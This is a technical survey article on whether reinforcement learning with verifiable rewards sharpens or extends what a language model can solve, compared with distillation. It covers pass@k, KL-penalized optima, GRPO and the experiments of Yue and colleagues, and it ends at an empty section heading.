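# Reinforcement learning and distillation: sharpening what a language model can already do, or extending it

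## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning (RL) and distillation are two common ways to make a language model better at mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers. Both start with a model that has already learned from a very large body of text (pretraining) and train it further (fine-tuning). In RL, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate solutions that a stronger model wrote.

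Both methods raise test scores, but researchers disagree about whether they do so in the same way. The disagreement arose from comparisons of models before and after RL. The trained model solves more problems on its first attempt, but when both models get several hundred attempts at each problem, the original often solves as many, and sometimes more. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, interpret this as sharpening. In their view, RL makes answers that were already available come up more often and adds no new ones, while distillation can add some. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), however, reports problems that the original model failed in all 256 attempts but that became solvable during ordinary RL training. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, finds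 that many published cases of the original model overtaking the trained one lack statistical support.

### What training does to a model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. For a fixed problem x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y, usually written π(y | x). Two runs on the same problem can give different solutions, one right and one wrong. The model's success rate on that problem, p, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which equals the total probability of all correct responses.

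Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeatedly adjusts this distribution to maximise the average reward. In the notation of Yue and colleagues, a verifier returns 1 if the final answer in a response is correct and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore the share of responses that are correct, so RLVR trains directly for first-attempt accuracy.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one large run in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step took 32 questions and sampled 16 responses, or rollouts, to each. Simple rules then scored them: for mathematics, a comparison of the final answer with the known one; for code, a set of test cases. A further reward of equal weight went to responses in the required format. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each rollout with the others for the same question:

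advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, and ignore the format reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how far one step may move the model. The next step samples from the updated model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

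No one shows the model a solution during that loop. It has to produce a correct response itself before the reward can favour one. If all 16 rollouts for a question fail, their rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing to that update.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on problems paired with responses, raising the probability of each token of a response given the tokens before it. Unlike reinforcement learning, it uses no sampling or reward during training. The responses may come from a person, another model, or the model itself. When they come from the model itself, researchers usually discard the wrong answers first.

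Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In reasoning research, this nearly always means SFT on the teacher's reasoning traces, the long written-out working before an answer. A student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning smaller open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, the successor of R1-Zero. It did not add an RL stage.

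Intuitively, distillation and RL should give different results because their training text comes from different sources. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), distillation changes which solution paths are available to the student, while RLVR without outside exploration mainly reweights paths the student samples for itself. This is a good reason to suspect a limit on RL, but it does not show where the limit lies, because the model doing the sampling changes at every step and what it learns on one problem can alter its chances of solving another.

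### Counting successes over many attempts

To tell a model that rarely finds an answer from one that never does, researchers use pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average over its problems. With k = 1 it is plain accuracy.

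The measure became standard through work on code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing Python, and showed three sample problems on which its success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, a single attempt almost always fails, but by the formula above, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 0.39. Over the full set of 164 problems, the model solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. This large gap between accuracy on the first attempt and success over many attempts existed well before RLVR.

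In practice nobody knows p. A researcher draws n responses and counts the c correct ones. Putting the observed rate c/n into the formula seems natural, but it gives estimates that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues use this instead:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If n = 4, c = 1 and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The naive formula gives 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44, because it is equivalent to putting each response back after drawing it, so the same wrong answer may be counted twice. Chen and colleagues drew 200 responses per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

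For any single problem, a higher p means a higher pass@k at every k. Two models can swap places only when one average covers several problems. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, show this with an invented test of three questions. One model has success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, the other 0.5 on all three. The uneven model has the higher accuracy, 0.601 against 0.5. With 256 attempts per question, though, it still has only about a 54% chance of ever solving its third question, so its pass@256 is about 0.845 against practically 1.0 for the even model. Filling in the budgets between and beyond gives the two curves:

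| Attempts per question (k) | Success rates 0.9, 0.9, 0.003 | Success rates 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The curves cross between the first attempt and the second. The uneven model then stays near two thirds for many attempts, because it already solves its two easy questions almost every time and its chance of solving the hard one rises very slowly. According to the sharpening account, RL turns results like those in the second column into results like those in the first. It makes the model more reliable on problems it already solves fairly often, but less likely to solve some of the hard ones.

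Real crossings occur at larger values of k and are much smaller. Kim and colleagues found that RL raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters from 60.6% to 74.2% on 500 competition problems, while pass@256 barely changed, going from 97.2% to 97.0%. Because the original model left only about 3% of the problems unsolved at pass@256, this test could not have shown much expansion even if RL had produced some.

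### Why "can produce" needs a budget

The last row of the table raises a difficulty. Given a thousand attempts the uneven model nearly catches up, so in some sense it could solve the third question all along. Followed to its end, this thought makes the question empty. At each step the network computes a score for every token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. An exponential is never zero. Every token therefore keeps some probability, and so does every finite response, including a correct proof of something the model has no practical chance of proving. Yue and colleagues concede that, with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would hit on a correct solution. (Many samplers do discard the least likely tokens, which cuts some responses off entirely, but where that cut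 falls is a setting that the researcher chooses.)

So a useful definition of what a model can do needs a threshold. Kim and colleagues treat a question as within a model's range only if p exceeds a small number, typically between 0.01 and 0.001. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) draw a fixed number of responses to each question and define the model's empirical support as the set of questions on which at least one response passes the check. This set is also called coverage, the reasoning boundary or, more plainly, the reachable set. It is always defined for a stated budget of responses.

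Whether a problem enters the reachable set depends heavily on the budget. In Yang's example, a problem with p = 0.01 enters the set at 256 attempts with probability 0.92, while one with p = 0.0001 enters with probability 0.025. With 8,192 attempts, the budget Wu and colleagues used in some of their mathematics comparisons, the second problem enters with probability 0.56 for the same model. A run of failures also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. After 256 wrong answers in 256 attempts, Kim and colleagues can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.012.

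A researcher can compare the reachable sets before and after training if the problems, budget, sampling settings and checker stay the same. Expansion refers to the problems that enter the set, and shrinkage to those that leave it. Both can occur even when the total number of solved problems doesn't change. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, on a small set of logic and language questions, the model solved 12 questions both before and after training, but only 10 were the same, so it gained two and lost two.

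*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) defines the terms by the pass@k curves instead. Sharpening means that pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays level or falls, and expansion means that both rise. This definition is convenient but measures only the net change, so a training run can bring some new problems within reach, lose slightly more than it gains, and still count as pure sharpening.

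The claims "RL cannot create anything new" and "RL brings new problems within reach" can therefore both be true. If training raises a problem's p from 0.0001 to 0.5, the correct responses already had some probability, and RL only reweighted them. But for anyone who samples 256 times, the problem goes from almost certainly unsolved to almost certainly solved. Part of the disagreement in this literature is about whether to call this change "new". Experiments can settle how often training produces such changes, from how low a starting probability, and how much it lowers success rates on other problems.

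### Which model came before

Papers usually say that they compare an RL-trained model with its "base model". Strictly, a base model has been pretrained but not fine-tuned for reasoning or dialogue. The model an RL run begins with, its starting model, is often not a base model in this sense. Yue and colleagues started from pretrained models for mathematics, but for code they compared RL-trained models with an instruction-tuned Qwen model and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The main "base" used by Wu and colleagues is also a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

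This distinction matters because if RL fails to widen the reachable set of a distilled model, it has failed to improve on pretraining plus whatever the teacher had already passed on. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* provides some direct evidence that the starting point matters. The study compared two ways of training checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. SFT followed by RL produced sharpening, while RL applied directly to the same checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The researchers guess that SFT had already shown the model correct solutions to the same questions, which left RL little to find. However, 32 attempts is a small budget for measuring the reachable set, and a gain at that point does not rule out a loss at several hundred.

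Even a true base model's pretraining data may include reasoning traces, since such text now circulates online. For that reason, DeepSeek ran one of its RL experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. After RL, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

### Where the question came from

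DeepSeek's researchers reported this pattern more than a year before it became controversial. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, they tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RL on two standard sets of mathematics problems. RL improved majority voting, in which the most common answer among K samples counts as the model's answer, but it did not improve pass@K. They concluded that RL seemed to be promoting correct responses from among the model's leading candidates rather than improving its "fundamental capabilities". They tested only one model, which had already been instruction-tuned before RL. The rewards came from a second, learned model, so the run was not quite RLVR in the present sense. The researchers also suspected that their training method contributed to the result, because it reused questions from the instruction-tuning stage and sampled responses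 with a simple method.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) agreed that models explored little during RL beyond the solutions that SFT models already produced. But in their runs, RL raised both single-answer accuracy and pass@96, while SFT raised one while lowering the other.

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* added distillation to the comparison. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL for over 10,000 steps and compared it with a Qwen model of the same size that had only been fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and the RL-trained one 47.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the scores were 57.2% and 40.2%. DeepSeek concluded that small models do better learning from a strong model than training with RL themselves, but added that progress beyond existing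 abilities may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs. R1 itself had gained much of its skill from RL on a far larger base model.

These scores are first-attempt accuracies. DeepSeek also reported majority votes over 64 samples, where distillation again scored higher, but did not report pass@k at large k for this pair of models. The results therefore don't show whether distillation widened the student's reachable set or only sharpened the student more effectively than RL did. Later in 2025, Yue and colleagues compared base, RL-trained and distilled models on pass@k over many attempts.

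## What the two training objectives imply

Part of the case for a limit on RL is mathematical. When the training objective penalizes drifting from the starting model, the best possible outcome is given by an exact formula that includes the starting model's probabilities as a factor. A response that had zero probability at the start therefore still has zero probability in that outcome. Distillation has no such formula limiting the student to what it could do before. The mathematics is correct, but people often draw much stronger conclusions from it than it supports.

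### The optimum of RL with a penalty

For one fixed problem, let q(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to response y, π(y) the probability under the model in training, and R(y) the reward. RL with a penalty looks for the π that maximises

(average of R(y) over responses from π) − β · KL(π‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from q:

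KL(π‖q) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / q(y)), summed over all responses y

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if π gives any probability to a response that has none under q.

The number β controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from its starting point, but papers define it in two ways. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, multiply the penalty by β, so a large β keeps the model close to its start. Wu and colleagues multiply it by 1/β, so a large β lets the model move further. From here on, β is the weight on the penalty, with Wu and colleagues' formulas converted to match.

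To find the optimum, define a candidate distribution

π*(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z. If we put this in place of R(y) in the objective, the q terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first part does not depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum. The result is much older than RLVR, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof.

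With a 0/1 reward, every correct response gets the factor exp(1/β) and every wrong one the factor 1, before division by Z. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, the success rate at the optimum is

p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

Put more simply, RL multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, with these results:

| Success rate at the start | Success rate at the optimum (β = 0.1) | Chance of a success in 256 attempts, at the start | Chance of a success in 256 attempts, at the optimum |
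|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9955 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.025 | 1.00 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.0003 | 0.996 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.00002 | 0.0000003 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained model would almost certainly solve, within 256 attempts, a problem that the starting model solves once in a million. That counts as expansion under the definition of the reachable set, and it follows from the same formula that people cite against expansion. β still limits how far the model can go. The success rate at the optimum passes one half when p is about exp(−1/β), or roughly 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1. Halving β to 0.05 lowers that threshold to about 2 in a billion.

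The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of the correct responses. Suppose a problem has two solutions, an algebraic one with probability 0.009 and a geometric one with probability 0.001. At β = 0.1 they rise to about 0.90 and 0.10, still nine to one. Wu and colleagues conclude that expected pass@k cannot fall for any k at this optimum, because every correct response gains by the same factor. This is hard to reconcile with the sharpening account's claim that RL makes models lose the ability to solve some hard problems. If that happens in real runs, the cause must be some way in which training departs from this optimum.

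The reweighting also doesn't have to narrow the model's output. Wu and colleagues give the example of a model that puts 0.9 on a wrong answer and 0.1 on the right one. Multiplying the odds of the right answer by nine brings both probabilities to 0.5, so the model is right more often and its output is more varied. This example contradicts a theorem in an earlier version of their paper, which stated that RLVR always reduces variety (measured as entropy).

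Korbak and colleagues interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, a belief updated on evidence. The starting model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and RL approximates the update. They were writing about RL from human preferences, but the algebra is the same when the reward comes from a checker. Their interpretation helps separate two ways of failing. The target distribution may be wrong, or training may approximate it badly. A neural network may not even be able to represent the target exactly.

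Some RLVR recipes drop the penalty. As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the distribution you would get by sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers. At β = 0, the formula no longer applies. Every distribution that produces only correct answers gets the maximum reward, including one that produces the same solution every time, and nothing in the objective favours the more varied ones. Korbak and colleagues call this loss of variety distribution collapse. It doesn't lower pass@k on a single problem, since a model that always gives one correct solution has a success rate of 1. It could lower pass@k considerably if the model used the same few approaches on problems where they don't work.

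### What a training run sees of that optimum

The optimum is defined over every possible response, but a training run learns only from its rollouts. With 8 rollouts on a problem where p = 0.001, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. If the run returns to the problem ten times and p hasn't changed in the meantime, the chance of sampling a correct response is still only about 8%. For p = 0.000001, the chance over ten visits is below 0.01%. The formula would raise this problem's success rate to 0.022, but the run would almost certainly never sample a correct response to reward.

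GRPO's advantage shows what happens in each case. If a fraction m of the rollouts in a group is correct, the mean reward is m and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). Putting these into the definition gives

- advantage of a correct rollout = √((1 − m)/m)
- advantage of a wrong rollout = −√(m/(1 − m))

With one success in eight, the correct rollout gets about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. A rare success therefore has a strong effect once it appears. If none appears, every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

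In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show how this affects the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the network's weights. The reward part of the update is each rollout's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, summed over the rollouts. When every rollout in a group fails, every advantage is zero, so the sum is zero. Cai and colleagues call these zero-advantage groups and point out that the problems a model cannot yet solve are the most likely to produce them. A group in which every rollout succeeds also has zero advantage, but the model has little left to learn on that problem.

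The model's weights still change when a batch contains a zero-advantage group, mainly because of the other problems in the batch. The KL penalty, if the recipe has one, also still contributes a gradient for that group, but it only pulls the model back towards its starting point.

Supervised fine-tuning does not depend on luck in this way. The contrast is clearest for a problem with exactly one correct response, y. The success rate p is then simply π(y), and ordinary calculus gives

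gradient of p = p × gradient of log π(y)

The left side is the gradient that RL without a penalty follows on average. The gradient on the right is the one SFT would follow if someone supplied y as a training example. RL's average gradient on this problem is therefore the SFT gradient multiplied by the chance of finding the answer. At p = 0.000001 it is a million times weaker, and it comes from very rare successes separated by long stretches with no signal. GRPO's scaling gives a rare success more weight, but it can't help before the first success.

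SFT works no matter how unlikely the response was under the student model. Suppose a teacher's trace is 2,000 tokens long and the student would have given each token a probability of 0.9. The whole trace then has a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹². The student would never write it by chance, yet SFT can raise the probability of every token in it. Such a low probability is weak evidence that the problem was out of reach, since a problem may have an enormous number of correct responses and the student may produce others easily. SFT also raises the probability of wrong traces just as readily as correct ones, unless someone has removed the wrong ones from the data.

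### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and SFT and RL minimise it in opposite directions. Let t be the teacher's distribution over responses. SFT on samples from the teacher minimises the average of −log π(y) over those samples, which equals the forward KL, KL(t‖π), plus a constant. Forward means that the target distribution comes first. RL with a penalty minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), as the derivation above showed.

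Forward KL averages over the target's responses. It is large when the model gives very little probability to responses that have substantial probability under the target, so the model has to cover the target's whole range to keep it low. Reverse KL averages over the model's own responses. It increases when the model produces text that is unlikely under the target, but leaving out some of the target's solutions increases it much less. The model can therefore settle on one of the target's modes, the separate clusters that contain most of the probability.

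An invented example shows the difference. The target uses method A with probability 0.48, method B with probability 0.48, and a confused mixture of the two with probability 0.04. Suppose the model is too limited to match this and can only become one of two things:

| Possible model | A | B | Mixture | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.65 |
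| Generalist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

Forward KL is lower for the generalist, which keeps both methods but produces the mixture half the time. The specialist has the lower reverse KL. It almost never produces the mixture, but it has nearly lost method B.

I would not rely much on the direction of the KL divergence, reverse in RL and forward in distillation, to explain why RL would narrow a model and distillation would widen it. Both directions have the same optimum if the model can match the target exactly, so reverse KL favors single modes only when the model can't. The direction also matters less than the target, which in RLVR is a reweighted copy of the starting model and in distillation is a teacher that may solve quite different problems.

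Researchers have switched from reverse to forward KL while keeping the target tied to the model itself. Korbak and colleagues report that generative distributional control, which minimises forward KL, gives results comparable to those of RL with a penalty, which minimises reverse KL. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that a sharpened version of a model's own distribution (the power distribution) is the optimum of one form of RL, then train the model towards it with ordinary supervised learning. This procedure uses forward KL without an outside teacher. Its target is derived entirely from the model's own probabilities, so changing the direction of KL cannot add a new source of solutions.

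Distillation can also use the student's own samples. The student writes a response, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to the tokens. Training then commonly minimises KL(π‖t). As in RL, the text comes from the student and the KL direction is reverse, but the target is the teacher, as in other forms of distillation. This objective is a special case of RL with a penalty, where β = 1 and the reward is log(t(y)/q(y)). The optimum is then q(y) × t(y)/q(y) = t(y), which does not depend on the starting model, provided q(y) > 0 wherever t(y) > 0.

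So the reward ties the result of RLVR to the starting model's habits, while neither the RL objective nor the use of a model's own samples does. The reward only marks responses correct or incorrect, so q determines everything else. A teacher's token probabilities carry much more information, and they are available even for failed responses. The student's sampling still matters in practice, because the teacher only scores text that the student writes. If a solution needs an opening that the student almost never generates, the student's samples will rarely reach the later steps.

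| Method | Source of the training text | Target distribution | If every attempt by the student fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | Student | Starting model, reweighted towards correct responses | No reward signal |
| SFT on the student's own correct answers | Student, after filtering | Starting model with wrong answers removed | No training data |
| Distillation on the student's own samples | Student | Teacher | The teacher's probabilities still give a signal |
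| Distillation on the teacher's traces | Teacher | Teacher | No effect on training |

### Can RL leave the starting model's support?

The support of a model is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. An earlier version of the paper by Wu and colleagues states as a theorem that RLVR cannot leave the starting model's support. The argument, with the practical conclusion that people often add to it, goes like this:

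1. An RL run begins with the starting model's distribution.
2. Each update uses only responses sampled from the current model.
3. A response with zero probability never turns up in a sample, so it contributes nothing to the update and its probability stays at zero.
4. Therefore the trained model cannot produce any response that the starting model could not.
5. Therefore RL cannot bring new problems within reach.

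The first step is true by definition. The claim that training uses the current model's samples is fair for ordinary RLVR, but not for recipes that add a teacher's solutions or hints to the rollouts.

The softmax gives every finite response a nonzero probability, so all of them are already in the starting model's support, and step 4 is true but vacuous. A sampler that discards unlikely tokens does set some probabilities to zero, but not permanently. The cutoff depends on the model's current probabilities, so a token discarded now may be kept after a few updates.

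Step 3 also contains a small but important mistake. A response's probability can change even when the response contributes nothing to an update. In a neural network the same weights produce every response, so an update that uses one response changes the probabilities of others.

To reach step 5, the argument needs a version with "very unlikely" in place of "impossible". The formula for the optimum already counts against that version, since at β = 0.1 it takes a success rate of 0.0001 to 0.69. The earlier version of Wu and colleagues' paper tries to fill the gap with a bound. Take a response whose probability under the starting model is at most τ, and a current model that has moved from the start by a KL divergence of at most δ. After one more reweighting, without added exploration, the probability of that response is at most

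exp(1/β) × (τ + √(2δ))

With β = 0.1, τ = 0.0001 and δ = 0, the bound is 2.2, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Even with a much heavier penalty, β = 1, and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.38, so a response's probability could still rise from one in ten thousand to more than one in three. The current version of the paper states that reweighting can expand practical access to solutions in the tail of the starting distribution.

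The remaining argument, from finite sampling, is more serious. The reward can't reinforce a correct response that the run never produces. This is close to decisive for a single problem trained in isolation. But real runs train one set of weights on thousands of problems, and the formula for the optimum doesn't account for this, because it treats each problem separately and lets π be any distribution.

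Suppose a hard problem takes 20 steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. Its success rate is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, so a training run would almost never produce a correct solution. The training set also contains problems that need only two such steps. The model solves those a quarter of the time, and 90% of groups of 8 rollouts contain at least one success. If practice on the short problems makes each step 95% reliable, and that skill carries over completely, the success rate on the hard problem rises to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even though no solution to that problem was ever rewarded.

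The example assumes that both problems use the same kind of steps and that the model can already apply them at the right points. If the hard problem needs an idea that no easier problem uses, training on easier problems won't help in this way. Because all problems share the same weights, training on one may also lower the success rate on another. Still, the example shows that a model can solve a problem after training even if it never solved that problem during training.

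Learning theory has results on both sides of this question. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study a related setting without a checker. The reward is the log-probability that the starting model gives to its own response, and the aim is a model that nearly always produces the starting model's single most likely response. The difficulty depends on the coverage coefficient, which is the average over problems of 1/q(y), where q(y) is the starting model's probability of its most likely response y. The coefficient is 100 if that probability is 0.01 on every problem, and a million if it is one in a million.

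They prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample responses from the starting model and compute their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. SFT on the best of many samples comes close to that minimum. The result makes precise the intuition behind the sharpening account, that good responses take many samples to find when the starting model rarely produces them.

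The same paper also describes how RL can avoid this limit. An RL method that keeps sampling as the model changes, and gets a bonus for exploring, can succeed without good coverage if the class of possible models has enough structure. Roughly, what the method observes on some responses must be informative about others it hasn't drawn. This is a formal result related to the example with the 20-step problem, and it has a similar weakness, because in unfavourable cases the structure is missing and exploration doesn't help.

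Neither theorem transfers directly to RLVR. A model's most likely response may be wrong, and Tomihari and Sato show that sharpening towards likely responses improves accuracy only to the extent that likelihood correlates with correctness. Huang and colleagues' lower bound covers methods that sample from the starting model throughout, whereas RLVR samples from a model that changes with every update. Their positive result requires deliberate exploration, but standard GRPO has no exploration bonus.

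## Base and RL-trained models compared over many attempts

Determining how far RL extends what a model can do in practice takes experiments as well as theory. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues released a broad comparison of real models before and after RL. It was later a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL-trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, a public collection of models that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues also included two other RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, because of their high AIME scores. For programming, they compared CodeR1-Zero and DeepCoder-14B with the fine-tuned models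 from which each had been trained. For problems with images, they trained a Qwen vision-language model themselves on geometry questions.

Both models in a pair got the same prompt, with no worked examples. They sampled at temperature 0.6, which favours likely tokens more strongly than the model's own probabilities do, and each response could be up to 16,384 tokens long. The number of responses per question ranged from 128 on the larger benchmarks to 1,024 on small, hard ones such as AIME.

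Without worked examples in the prompt, a base model often produces badly formatted or nonsensical text, which lowers its score at k = 1, where it gets a single attempt. Part of RL's large gain at k = 1 therefore probably comes just from learning to answer in the expected form. Formatting matters less at large k, because the model needs only one correct, well-formed answer among its k attempts.

In mathematics, the RL-trained models did better with few attempts (small k), but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128, or roughly 24 problems. On AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind them as k increased. The programming and image tests gave similar curves. Programs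 had to pass every unit test, which is nearly impossible by luck. For mathematics, the researchers read some of the successful solutions themselves.

At the same temperature, the RL-trained model's samples tend to be more alike than the base model's, which may put it at a disadvantage. Yue and colleagues therefore raised its temperature until its token probabilities were about as spread out as the base model's. On AMC 2023, another competition set, this took a temperature of 0.9. The RL-trained model did slightly better at large k than before but still trailed the base model, so low sampling variety explains only part of the difference.

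### Which problems changed

A curve averages over a whole benchmark, so Yue and colleagues also looked at individual problems. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Minerva, they made a histogram of the share of attempts that were correct on each problem. After RL, fewer problems had low success rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more had rates close to 1. But more problems also had a rate of exactly 0. Together these changes make the curves cross. (With 128 attempts, a rate of 0 only puts p below about 0.023 with 95% confidence.)

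They then listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. The RL-trained models thus solved almost nothing new, which is stronger evidence for sharpening than the curves, because a curve shows only the net change.

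NVIDIA reported that its AceReason-Nemotron model solved four other AIME problems that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues answered on their project website that the starting model could solve all four with more sampling, taking up to 1,024 samples for three of them and 5,120 for the last. If the starting model solves that last problem about once in 5,000 attempts, it has only about a 1% chance of solving it within 64. RL made it solvable within 64. Both groups reported their results correctly, and whether RL expanded what the model can do depends on how many attempts are allowed.

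Yue and colleagues accept that RL might find a correct answer with a 1 in 10,000 or 100,000 chance of being sampled, but think it very unlikely to find one at 1 in 10 billion. They say they are not claiming that RL can never extend reasoning, and they leave open that larger models and more training data could change the result.

### How much reachable skill RL leaves unused

Yue and colleagues define the sampling efficiency gap as the difference between the base model's pass@256 and the trained model's pass@1. The gap would be zero if RL turned every problem the base model could solve in 256 attempts into one it solved every time. To measure the gap, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with six RL algorithms on the same 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. The algorithms differ mainly in how they determine whether a rollout did better than expected. For example,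 PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, while GRPO compares rollouts within a group. None of the runs used a KL penalty.

They tested the results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, the 500 competition problems mentioned earlier. All scores are percentages:

| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
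| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |

The gap is more than 40 points for every algorithm on Omni-MATH, but only 21 to 23 points on the easier MATH500. Its size also depends on the limit of 256 attempts, since allowing more would raise the supposed ceiling.

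The gap is nearly as large on the training problems, where the six runs reached only 24% to 31% on the first attempt, compared with a base pass@256 of 67.2%. This is partly because the runs were short. At the point shown in the table, the GRPO run had taken 150 steps, each with 128 problems and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 77 attempts at each training problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, a run that short has only about a 26% chance of producing a correct rollout for it, unless progress on other problems raises the success rate on this one.

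The table also weakens the claim that base models always overtake RL-trained ones. At 256 attempts, three of the six trained models score slightly higher than the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six do on MATH500. These differences amount to a handful of problems, so they are poor evidence that RL extended what the model can do, but the base model hasn't overtaken the trained models in these cases either. With further GRPO training, the trained model did fall behind. In the original paper, Yue and colleagues wrote that base models consistently surpass RL-trained ones as the number of attempts, k, grows. In their NeurIPS talk, they said only that RL-trained models do not surpass base models at large k, which fits these results better. They also reported a preliminary test in which the pattern held for Magistral Medium, a much stronger model trained purely with RL.

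### Counting gains and losses

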